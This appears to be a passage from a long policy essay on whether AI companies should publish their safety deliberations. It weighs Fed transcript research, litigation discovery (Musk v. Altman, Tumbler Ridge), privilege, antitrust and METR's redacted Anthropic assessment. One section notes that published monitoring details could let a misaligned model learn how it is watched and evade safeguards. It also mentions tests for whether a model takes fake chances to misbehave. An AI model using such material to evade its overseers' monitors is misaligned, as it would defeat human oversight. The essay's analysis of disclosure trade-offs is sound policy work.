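Greenspan's growing authority may have discouraged people from opposing him. *Is There a Limit on FOMC Dissents?* offers a more specific version of this idea. Members voted in alphabetical order, and their willingness to dissent depended partly on their place in that order and on how many colleagues had already dissented. The committee seems to have had an unspoken limit on how much disagreement it would show. That limit may have deprived the public of useful information, since dissents helped predict later changes in interest rates.

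Former officials describe a similar norm. Meyer, who never dissented as a governor, wrote that members were expected to rally around the majority view once it was clear. Thornton (2021), in *The Fed Suffers From Too Much Groupthink*, blames a culture in which governors think alike. Lacker (2024) treats the scarcity of dissents and the increasing uniformity of public statements as strong evidence that Fed officials' views had become less diverse. If that is right, a more private meeting wouldn't have produced much more disagreement.

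Governors have recently started dissenting again. In July 2025, Michelle Bowman and Christopher Waller voted for a rate cut when the majority wanted to wait. Stephen Miran joined the Board in September and dissented at each of the year's three remaining meetings. In *New Era of Fed FOMC Dissent Expected* (January 2026), the bank MUFG forecast a lasting move away from the very low dissent rates of the previous 30 years. It thought the size of the change would depend on who succeeded Jerome Powell as chair and on how political monetary policy became.

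The Fed's transcript rules hadn't changed when governors dissented in 2025, so publishing transcripts can't by itself prevent governors from dissenting. The long period without dissents from governors must have had other causes, even if publicity contributed to it. A dissenting vote also doesn't show that the discussion was frank, because a governor may want the public or the president to notice it. Outsiders can't compare the 2025 votes with what members said in the meetings until about January 2031, when the transcripts are due.

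### Better preparation and better decisions

Most of these researchers agree that the style of the meetings changed. After 1993, members relied more on prepared remarks, and governors in particular became less likely to disagree with the chair in front of the committee. Fewer agree about the bank presidents. Hansen and colleagues think presidents responded more strongly than governors to career concerns. Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that governors care more about their reputations than presidents do. After controlling for economic conditions, they also estimate that publicity made presidents less inclined to conform.

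Nobody has shown that publishing transcripts led the Fed to set better or worse interest rates. A member who quotes 12 figures has probably prepared more than a member who quotes eight, but all 12 might support a view she already held. Preparation can also replace discussion. If everyone arrives with a finished speech, each person may be better informed than before, while the committee does less to combine what they know.

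A 2015 study by Cannon, summarised by Calomiris and Mamaysky, comes closest to testing whether members' words became less informative. Before 1993, the tone of bank presidents' remarks predicted the state of the economy well in advance, and the tone of governors' remarks tracked it as it happened. Afterwards, the presidents' tone still predicted the economy, but the governors' tone began to move in the opposite direction from it, as if they were hiding what they thought. However, the study covers only what members revealed in the meetings, and the governors may have understood the economy well and discussed it elsewhere.

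Meade and Stasavage speculate that publicity may have had a more serious consequence by letting Greenspan's views dominate, and they note that some people later thought interest rates had stayed too low for too long. To show that publicity led to worse policy, researchers would need to know what the committee would have done in private and whether the doubters would have been right.

An AI company could design a better test than the Fed's unplanned one. Before each meeting, committee members could privately estimate how likely a model was to cause serious harm and give their estimates to an outsider. If the company then began publishing its discussions, researchers could check whether members who privately reported concern still voiced it in meetings, and whether the committee's decisions reflected their doubts.

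## What a written record costs in court

Arthur Burns had the Fed stop writing its detailed memoranda in 1976 partly because he feared they would attract lawsuits. An AI company faces more legal risk because people who think a model harmed them can sue its maker for damages.

Keeping a record is risky even if the company never publishes it. In the discovery stage of a US lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant internal documents. A company can't avoid this by promising its staff that their messages will stay private. A judge may order the other side to keep documents confidential, but the public can usually see what the lawyers use at trial.

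Publishing a record adds to this risk because people can then read it without suing. Suppose one of the 11 customers who got past Larkfield's filter had hurt somebody. In a lawsuit, the victim's lawyers could demand the committee's votes, the written objection and any messages about a rival's launch. If Larkfield had published its decision record, they and every other potential plaintiff could have read the objection before filing a case.

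### What became public in Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how far discovery can reach. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. In 2024 he sued the company, Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of abandoning its charitable mission for profit.

Brockman had kept a journal on his laptop since 2010 to think through important decisions. *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* (Cohen) reports that nobody knew about it until January 2026, when Musk's lawyers revealed that they had hundreds of pages and had already questioned him about them. *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk* (Swift, 2026) reports that the public learned what some of the entries said from newly unsealed court documents.

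The most damaging entries date from late 2017, when the founders were arguing about whether OpenAI needed a for-profit company. In September, Brockman asked himself what would "take me to $1B". On November 6, he wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they switched to a for-profit structure three months later, "it was a lie". Fortune (2026) reported that he wrote this after he and Altman assured Musk at a meeting that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit.

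Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted the November entry on January 15 when she refused to throw out Musk's fraud allegations. She cited it alongside an email in which board member Shivon Zilis told Musk that Brockman wanted to keep the nonprofit structure, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026).

OpenAI responded the next day by publishing more of the same notes. Musk's lawyers had quoted him as insisting that OpenAI stay an "essentially" philanthropic endeavour. In the longer passage quoted in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk asks how to turn the nonprofit into a "B-corp or C-corp or something", both for-profit structures. OpenAI also argued that Brockman wrote about lying while the founders were considering Musk's demand that they commit to the nonprofit. On this reading, Brockman was explaining why they shouldn't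 make a promise they might break, and they never made it. But the longer passages also included the unflattering line "the true answer is that we want him out". On another occasion, OpenAI published the founders' early emails in its own defence.

Discovery also exposed a dispute over whether a model needed a safety review. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and a board member, wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it to the independent directors as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. The memo became Exhibit 19 when he was questioned under oath in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). One section of the memo concerned whether GPT-4 Turbo had to go before the DSB, an internal board that reviewed new models. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, later testified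 that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip such a review.

The memo was weaker evidence than its length suggests. Sutskever said that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. He didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, and he had never asked Jason Kwon, the colleague whose opinion Altman had supposedly misrepresented. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". If OpenAI had published the memo in 2023, readers would have seen its serious accusations without these qualifications.

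Sutskever's lawyer objected that details of how the board fired Altman in 2023 had little to do with the case. OpenAI's lawyer answered that a magistrate judge had ruled the events of that November relevant. A company therefore can't easily predict which of its discussions will come up in a lawsuit.

At the trial in April and May 2026, Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and the former director Helen Toner to attack Altman's credibility (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Toner testified that the directors had worried about his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Altman told the court he was honest and trustworthy. A text Murati sent him the weekend he was fired, "Sam this is very bad", became an internet joke (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026).

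### The verdict

On May 18 a nine-member advisory jury decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), the jurors evidently thought he had known of the conduct he complained about more than three years before he sued. The Decoder (2026) reported that the verdict form covered only the time limit, so the jury never decided whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise.

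Musk said he would appeal. The judge said the time limit was a factual question and that plenty of evidence supported the jury's answer. Fortune (2026) explained that this makes the decision harder to overturn.

The verdict therefore doesn't show how much Brockman's journal would have hurt OpenAI if the jury had ruled on the main accusations. The journal still helped Musk get to trial. Until the verdict, OpenAI and Microsoft risked having to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and Altman and Brockman could have lost their jobs.

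The outcome also suggests a legal advantage of openness. For many claims, the time limit for suing starts when the plaintiff knew, or should have known, about the conduct, so publishing a decision promptly may start it earlier. Whether posting the record on a website would be enough depends on the claim and on who could be expected to read it.

### Private notes as evidence

OpenAI's lawyer asked Brockman what audience he had written his journal for, and he answered, "Myself." This made the journal persuasive evidence, because people tend to believe a note its writer never meant to show anyone, particularly when it embarrasses him. But someone writing for himself leaves out background he already knows and tries out ideas he may drop by the next day. OpenAI had to supply the missing context more than eight years later, when everybody knew it had an interest in how the journal was interpreted.

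A careful decision record from 2017 might have helped if it had stated that the founders were considering a for-profit company and had declined to commit to the nonprofit for that reason. It would have been more convincing than an explanation written during a lawsuit. But Musk's lawyers would still have obtained the journal and looked for differences between the two. A decision record can protect a company when its official reasons match what its leaders write privately, but if they differ, the false record gives the other side proof of what the company wanted people to believe.

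Some executives may conclude they should write less. Brockman testified that he stopped writing about OpenAI in his journal in 2023, though he didn't say why. Technology investors discussing the trial on the podcast *All-In* could hardly believe he had kept a journal. Cohen points out that Andy Grove, the longtime chief executive of Intel, filled notebooks to sharpen his thinking. If fear of discovery stops leaders from doing this, they may make worse decisions and leave less evidence.

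### Losing legal privilege

Attorney–client privilege, the main exception to discovery, protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege protects what an employee tells a company's lawyer but not the underlying facts. The federal appeals court that covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, asks whether legal advice was the main purpose of a communication, so inviting a lawyer to a release meeting doesn't make the meeting privileged.

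Giving a lawyer a copy of an existing document doesn't protect it from disclosure. Sutskever had written a second memo, about Brockman, and his lawyer told him not to answer some questions about who had copies. Musk's lawyer replied that giving copies to lawyers "doesn't make them privileged". That is the general rule, although Sutskever's conversations with his lawyers about the memo could still be protected.

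A company that publishes legal advice loses legal privilege over whatever it publishes. It may also have to hand over unpublished advice on the same subject, especially if it uses the published part to defend itself in court. If Larkfield announced that its lawyers had approved the release and later relied on that approval as a defence, a court could let the plaintiff see what else the lawyers had said. Larkfield could avoid most of this problem by keeping legal advice in a memo separate from the decision record.

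Sharing privileged material with a few outsiders can cause the same loss. In 2012 the same appeals court ruled that someone who had voluntarily given privileged documents to the government could not withhold them from an opponent in a private lawsuit. This gives companies a good legal reason to keep privileged material from embedded evaluators.

### Proof that the company knew

Disagreement logs create a different risk, because an objection that turns out to be right can be evidence that the company knew about a danger. In California, a jury can add punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim, if there is clear and convincing evidence of conscious disregard for other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or senior manager must generally have taken part in the wrongdoing or approved it. Larkfield's record would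 name its chief executive as the person who overruled the safety committee, which could make such involvement much easier to prove.

The best-known example is the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could catch fire when the car was hit from behind. In a case that a California appeals court decided in 1981, jurors saw evidence that Ford's managers knew about the weakness from crash tests and that a fix would have been cheap. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. Ford had kept the evidence private, but that didn't prevent the award.

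OpenAI faces a case much closer to an AI company's own deliberations. OpenAI has said that it considered telling the police about the activities of the shooter in the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, months before the attack but didn't, according to Fortune's *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). One complaint, described by Michigan Public (2026), alleges that an automated system flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for planning gun violence, that a safety team urged managers to notify the authorities, and that OpenAI's leaders chose to close the account instead.

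Altman apologised to Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police. More plaintiffs sued in September, claiming that OpenAI executives had put the company's image ahead of safety (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). In December a California judge ordered the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT made public (CP24, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

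If the allegations are accurate, a decision record from June 2025 would have listed calling the police as a rejected option and the safety team's warning as the main objection to that decision. Such a record would help the plaintiffs a great deal, but they can seek the team's messages in discovery even without it. If OpenAI had published the record in 2025 with the user's identity removed, outsiders might also have questioned its handling of such warnings before anyone was hurt.

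A written objection can also help the company that received it. In an ordinary negligence case, the court considers whether the company took reasonable care, and a record may show that it investigated a warning, added protections and had sensible reasons for going ahead. But a company that discusses many unlikely dangers will accumulate many objections, and after an accident, a plaintiff can pick the one that proved right. Experts regularly disagree about catastrophic AI risks, and how a jury would treat a documented dissent about one is untested.

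### Selling shares to the public

Ortutay and O'Brien report that in May 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's AI firm were all moving towards selling shares to the public. A company that does this is generally liable to investors for an important error in the document it files to sell its shares, even if nobody intended to mislead anyone. Under a broader rule against fraud, investors can also sue over false or misleading statements if the company knew they were wrong or was reckless about their accuracy.

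Publishing deliberations makes contradictions easier to find. Suppose Larkfield told investors that it released models only after resolving its safety committee's concerns. Its record for Larkfield 4 shows that the chief executive overruled the committee. An investor who lost money after an accident could find the contradiction in the published record, without a leak.

Publication adds more to the risk when investors sue for fraud than it does in an ordinary injury case. Under a 1995 federal law, these investors must usually describe specific facts that strongly suggest the defendant knew a statement was false. They generally can't use discovery to find those facts until a judge has decided that their complaint is good enough to proceed. A published transcript could give them the facts before then.

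Companies also have a legal reason to say little. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that silence alone can't support a private lawsuit under the main federal antifraud rule, though a half-truth can. A company that publishes part of its reasoning therefore has to check whether leaving out the rest makes the published part misleading. However, the rules for share sales require some disclosures, so silence is not always safe. Publishing can also protect a company, because investors who could read about a risk before buying shares will find it harder to claim that the company hid it.

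Before a share offering, US law also restricts statements that could promote the shares, so publishing a transcript full of sales forecasts could cause legal trouble even if every forecast was honest. These rules are settled, but courts have rarely applied them to AI safety disputes. It is unclear, for example, when a split on a safety committee would matter enough to investors that the company had to disclose it.

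### When rivals read the plans

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain competition. The Supreme Court has held that exchanging information, even about prices, is not automatically illegal, because it can make a market work better. The risk is greater when companies share current prices or future plans, because they can then coordinate more easily without a formal agreement.

Making a statement in public doesn't remove that danger. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed newspaper coupon inserts, told investment analysts on a call how the company would end a price war with its only major rival. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treated this as an invitation to collude. Valassis settled in 2006 and agreed not to do it again, so no court decided whether the FTC was right.

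An AI company could make a similar mistake for better reasons. A transcript might record an executive saying that the company would delay a dangerous model if its rivals delayed theirs. Some people would welcome this as restraint, but a competition lawyer might see an offer to limit what customers can buy. Publishing a decision to wait based only on the company's own test results would carry much less legal risk. No US court has yet judged an understanding between AI companies to slow down for safety reasons.

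A company can lower this risk by removing prices, launch dates and plans that depend on rivals, and by waiting to publish the rest until it is out of date. It would then publish the safety reasoning, which has less commercial value. These cuts would also remove the evidence that a rival's launch had influenced a decision.

AI companies already use antitrust law against each other. A Texas jury is due to hear a case in March 2027 in which Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the market for AI chatbots (凤凰网, *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋*, 2026). Apple settled in September. The Oakland case may also have a second phase about Musk's antitrust claims (Swift, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, 2026). Neither dispute arose from published deliberations, but a company that publishes its deliberations should expect its rivals' lawyers to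 read them closely.

### How companies keep evidence out of the record

Google's internal chats show how fear of lawsuits changes what people write down. One-to-one chats disappeared after 24 hours unless an employee turned history on. A company that expects a lawsuit must legally preserve relevant evidence, but Google left employees to decide which chats to keep. Some asked colleagues to turn history off before discussing a sensitive subject.

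In March 2023 Judge James Donato, hearing an antitrust case brought by the game company Epic, found that Google had failed to take reasonable steps to save chats and had intended to keep them out of the litigation. He later told the jury it could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case. The jury found against Google that December, although nobody can tell how much the missing chats affected the verdict.

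Two other federal judges criticised Google for similar conduct. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, who ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, was disturbed by how far it had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail. Google had also trained employees to copy lawyers into sensitive messages. Mehta did not penalise Google for the missing chats because doing so would not have changed his ruling. In April 2025 Leonie Brinkema, who heard a case about Google's advertising business, wrote that the company's handling of evidence and misuse of privilege might deserve a penalty, but she didn't need to impose one either.

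Google had no plans to publish these chats, so the prospect of discovery was enough to make people avoid a record. Requiring AI companies to publish their deliberations would probably strengthen that habit, much as the Fed's transcripts may have encouraged pre-meetings. The rulings limit how far a company can take this habit once it expects a lawsuit, but they don't require anyone to take detailed notes. A company may also delete old messages under a routine policy, unless it has some other duty to keep them.

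Delaware has made it harder for shareholders to obtain informal records. Many large US companies are incorporated there, including Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company. Shareholders of a Delaware company can demand certain records before suing if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating possible misconduct. Courts sometimes ordered companies to hand over emails when the formal records were inadequate, but a law signed in March 2025 limits most demands to a list of formal documents, including board and committee minutes and the materials directors received for their decisions.

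A shareholder can still get equivalent records if the company has no minutes, and can get other specific records by showing a compelling need with strong evidence. The law also doesn't limit discovery once a lawsuit reaches that stage. But it gives executives a reason to make frank arguments in messages rather than in board papers, which shareholders can get more easily.

Minutes that leave out an important subject can also hurt directors in court. In 2019 Delaware's highest court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board's minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety, which helped support the claim that the directors had made no real effort to oversee it. A court might similarly expect the board of an AI company to discuss catastrophic risks, though this is untested. The directors would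 then need minutes of those discussions to defend themselves.

### Possible protections

Waiting several years before publishing reduces some of these risks, because investors are less likely to trade on old records and the time limits for many claims expire. California generally gives people two years to sue over an injury. That period can start later if the victim had no reasonable way to discover the cause, so a company that hides the relevant facts for five years could still be sued when it publishes them. Litigants can also still seek the records through pretrial discovery before they are published.

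Another option is to protect honest self-criticism from disclosure. In 1970 a federal court in Washington, DC, refused to let a patient's lawyers see the minutes of meetings at which hospital staff had reviewed their own work. It reasoned that doctors would stop criticising one another if their comments could end up in a malpractice case. Some courts extended this protection to other organisations, calling it the self-critical analysis privilege, but many others have rejected it.

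In 1992, the federal appeals court that covers California refused to apply the self-critical analysis privilege to a cruise company's routine safety reviews from before an accident. The court thought companies already had enough reasons to conduct them, including avoiding accidents and lawsuits. An AI company based in California would therefore be unwise to count on the privilege to protect a safety committee's discussion before a release.

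Congress could create a narrower protection, as it did for hospitals in 2005. Hospitals can send certain safety analyses to specialised organisations that look for patterns in medical errors, and these analyses are generally privileged, though a patient's original medical records are not. A similar law for AI could protect a safety committee's discussion while leaving test results and the final decision open to discovery. But victims would lose some evidence, and companies would have a reason to label as much as possible as safety analysis.

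Aviation offers a more detailed model. Airliners record what pilots say in the cockpit, and investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can listen to the recording after an accident. Federal law forbids the board to release the audio, but the board publishes the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident, usually when it releases most of its other factual evidence or holds a public hearing.

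People suing over the crash can get the rest only if a judge reviews it in private and decides that they can't get a fair trial without it. Even then, the judge must restrict who can see it. Another rule keeps the board's conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages, so investigators can say what went wrong without deciding who has to pay.

An AI company could record its release meetings under a similar arrangement and seal the recordings. If a model caused a serious accident, independent investigators would listen to the relevant meetings and publish the passages that helped explain it. Executives would know that outsiders could check what they said, but they wouldn't have to speak as if every remark would be published. Families and other companies would learn from the mistake without waiting for a trial.

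A company can't create this protection by itself, because its promise to keep recordings sealed doesn't bind a court. Congress would have to restrict their use in lawsuits, choose an investigator and define what counts as an accident. The scheme would also reveal nothing about a reckless decision that happened to turn out well. And executives who dislike the recorder can talk somewhere else, while pilots have to talk to each other in the cockpit as they fly the plane.

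## What must be withheld, and what withholding costs

Even if a law kept a company's records out of lawsuits, some of their contents would be unsafe to publish. An information hazard is a harm that comes from true information reaching people who can misuse it, and a meeting about releasing a model can easily produce several. At Larkfield, a researcher might say in one sentence that a new training method made the model better at biology, that the filter fails when users phrase a request in a certain way, and that a particular customer has already noticed.

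A company can wait before publishing such material, cut it permanently, or show it only to someone who has promised confidentiality. The right choice depends on the kind of secret.

### Five kinds of sensitive material

A description of a research method could save a rival months of work. Delaying publication helps, because the method loses its value once rivals discover it themselves or find something better, but nobody knows in advance how long that will take. Redacting the method usually does little harm to readers' understanding, since they can judge most release decisions without knowing how the company trained the model. It does more harm if staff were arguing about the method itself, for instance because some feared it would teach the model to hide its reasoning. An outsider would then have to read the details in confidence.

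A company often needs to withhold a weakness in a filter or monitoring system only until engineers have fixed it. Showing it to a confidential reader can even make the company safer. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. They also distinguish the monitors and filters that catch violations from methods of shaping a model's behaviour, which a company can generally describe without exposing a specific weakness.

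AI models may read these records too. Charnock and colleagues warn that details about safeguards could help a misaligned model evade them. A model trained on internet text might learn from an old transcript how its developer monitors it, and delaying publication would not help if the developer still used the same monitoring system.

A company has to permanently withhold instructions for making a pathogen. It can still publish that a test gave a worrying result, although naming the exact laboratory step the model helped with might reveal too much. Details about hacking are often easier to handle, because the maker of a vulnerable program can fix it before the AI company publishes what its model found. In either case, someone with the right expertise can check the withheld passages in confidence, but each additional copy creates some risk.

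Customers' names and private facts about employees seldom matter to outsiders, and a company can remove them with little loss. Delaying publication is a poor substitute for removing them, since a complaint about a colleague may still hurt somebody ten years later. Sometimes a company can give a number instead of names. Charnock and colleagues suggest disclosing roughly how many employees can use an internal model and how senior they are, which helps outsiders judge the risk of misuse by insiders.

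Some plans fail if they become known in advance. A company might be preparing a surprise security drill, negotiating with a chip supplier, or testing whether a model will take a fake opportunity to misbehave. It can publish the plan after carrying it out, unless it wants to use the same approach again.

Embarrassment is not a good reason to withhold anything, but it is hard to separate from the good reasons. A weak safeguard is both a security risk and an embarrassment, and a reader who sees only a redaction can't tell which one worried the company. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could keep some reviews confidential to protect a company's reputation. The company might then be more open with the evaluators, but the public would lose some of the information it most needs.

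### How long to wait

These secrets stay sensitive for very different lengths of time. If a company applied one delay to a whole transcript, it would have to withhold everything until the longest-lived secret, perhaps a training method, was safe to publish. It could instead publish in stages, releasing each cut passage after a specified event, such as the repair of a filter.

AI also changes much more in five years than monetary policy does. FOMC members reading a transcript from 2021 would recognise their current job, setting the same interest rate with much the same data. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had until October 2025. If that pace continued, a transcript released after five years would describe a company ten years behind, measured by the earlier rate of progress. Most of the research secrets in it would be harmless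 to reveal by then, but most of the warnings would be useless too. At that pace, a delay of two and a half years would protect a research secret roughly as well as five years did before.

Charnock and colleagues want companies to report every 90 days on the models they use internally, or sooner if that use changes significantly. A company that followed this advice would publish about 20 reports in the five years the Fed waits to release a meeting transcript.

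### Risks and remedies for each disclosure

Charnock and colleagues also worked through what a company might reveal about these internal models. They think companies can manage most of the risks:

| What the company discloses | Main risk | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| How internal models are related to public ones | Rivals learn about a new training run long before the release. | Tell auditors and regulators first, and the public after a short delay. |
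| Share of computing power that goes to internal models | Rivals learn the company's priorities and may speed up their own research in response. | Publish a rough or normalised figure, and give details only to regulators or under a confidentiality agreement. |
| Scores on tests related to AI research | Frequent testing takes a lot of work. | Report scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. |
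| What the models do, and how independently | Rivals copy a way of working, or weak oversight alarms the public. | Publish a general description and give details to trusted outsiders. |
| Safeguards, and attempts to break them | Attackers learn where the weaknesses are. | Publish a redacted account and send the full documents through secure channels. |
| Internal rules and audits | Readers discover poor practices. | Publish a summary and allow a confidential review. |

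They pick out four low-risk disclosures for companies that find the whole list too demanding: the worrying behaviours a company watches for and its planned responses, the main differences in ability between its internal and public models, the safeguards on the internal models, and the share of changes to its training systems that a human expert reviews.

The remedies work better for facts about models than for arguments between people. A summary can usefully tell readers that models write most of a company's training code. But a summary stating that a committee discussed the risks thoroughly is nearly worthless, because readers want to know what the members said and whether anyone answered them.

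Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders can't easily verify a report without access to the models and systems it describes, so a company could understate its risks. They think companies have little incentive to do this, because the report could later be evidence that they had misled people. Most of their remedies depend on a trusted outsider who reads the details while the public gets a summary. METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is the fullest test of that arrangement so far.

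### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

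The researchers saw data on different stages of training, the computing power used for each, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts of how a future model would perform. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling this access unprecedented. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), however, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic also had a broader right to redact the published assessment than it has under the October terms for embedded evaluators.

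Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the improvement were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and it was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent research from accelerating further over the next year.

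The main evidence readers can examine is an index combining scores from many tests. In METR's central analysis, Anthropic's scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 (little change) to 2.9 (nearly triple the pace). When METR included models from other developers, the figure was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this gap could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

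METR's conclusion of "about twice" therefore depends partly on other evidence, and Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic also cut the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to take METR's word that there are no obvious ones.

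METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table and notes elsewhere in the assessment together describe every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. They wouldn't know this if METR had left the evidence out without saying so. But METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

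Anthropic let METR publish some of its weakest evidence, but readers can examine little of the strongest. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

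Seeing the redacted evidence might not have settled the question. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. This ambiguity makes the redactions a greater loss to readers, who have to trust METR's interpretation even though its own team was not unanimous. If Anthropic had redacted a simple measurement, readers would only have to trust METR to report it accurately.

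### Two versions of the August risk report

METR also reviewed what Anthropic wrote on the same subject in its August 2026 risk report, which has a public and a private version. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the company was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it "plausible" that the true figure was above two.

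METR's published review is consistent with Brinsa's account. METR confirms that it read a private version. Despite its doubts about the early warning threshold, it agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. Brinsa adds that METR used figures in the private report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

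The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, so it wasn't false. But a reader would naturally take "not yet" to mean the company was confident it hadn't doubled its speed, when it privately thought it might already have done so.

The omission protected no obvious secret. Rivals can't learn how to train a model from an admission that a number is uncertain. Anthropic had already told them that its research was significantly faster, which weakens any argument that they might race harder if they thought it had doubled its speed. Anthropic also could have removed any non-public information from METR's review, so it apparently allowed the private wording to become public in November.

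Companies can also leave evidence out of a report altogether. For Anthropic's February risk report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that the company had redacted from the public version, and on a separate private document that contained an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring for signs of faster research. Readers can see that a passage has been redacted, but they may never learn that a separate document exists unless an evaluator mentions it.

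### A British request for the full assessment

On November 27, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted assessment. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he gave the company a week to supply it or explain each redaction. The committee was already looking into AI security and had invited Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in September to give evidence. One of its possible questions was whether companies should decide for themselves if their models need independent safety tests, according to *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (UK Parliament, 2026).

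Anthropic refused on December 4. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote to Byrne that the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other developers. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". White did not explain individual redactions or give a date for lifting them.

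Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that a good reason not to publish commercial information doesn't justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee. He also thought White's answer reinforced the concern that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Anthropic has a serious argument for the redactions. Its chief executive wants the industry to slow down, and a detailed account of how the company doubled its pace could help rivals speed up. Without the right to redact, Anthropic might also have shown METR much less. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions, but he accepts them if the assessment would not have happened without them.

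But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and outsiders can't tell how many Anthropic would have made for safety alone. Brinsa notes that METR recorded the company's reason for the redactions without endorsing it. METR also acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

A second confidential reader would reduce that reliance. Parliament has a strong claim to see the evidence, but a committee of politicians may not be the best place to keep it secret. METR has new staff practise handling sensitive questions. It warns them that they can reveal a secret through a calendar entry on a meeting-room display, or by denying that METR has access to something. MPs who question companies in public would find it hard to be that careful.

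The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, may be a better choice. It has already tested unpublished versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, according to Charnock and colleagues. It could read the full assessment and tell the committee whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to compel disclosure from Anthropic by subpoena.

Anthropic could also set an expiry date for each redaction. If its research is moving as fast as METR thinks, many of the methods it is protecting may be out of date within a year or two, and it could then publish the evidence without helping its rivals much.

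## What outsiders have learned from published deliberations

The dispute over METR's redactions matters only if readers would have learned something from the missing evidence. Supporters of publication assume that outsiders learn more from a record than from the decision alone, and that somebody then uses what they learned. Only a few cases can test these assumptions. In most of them, outsiders did learn something new, but decisions that changed as a result are much harder to find.

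### The Fed in the financial crisis

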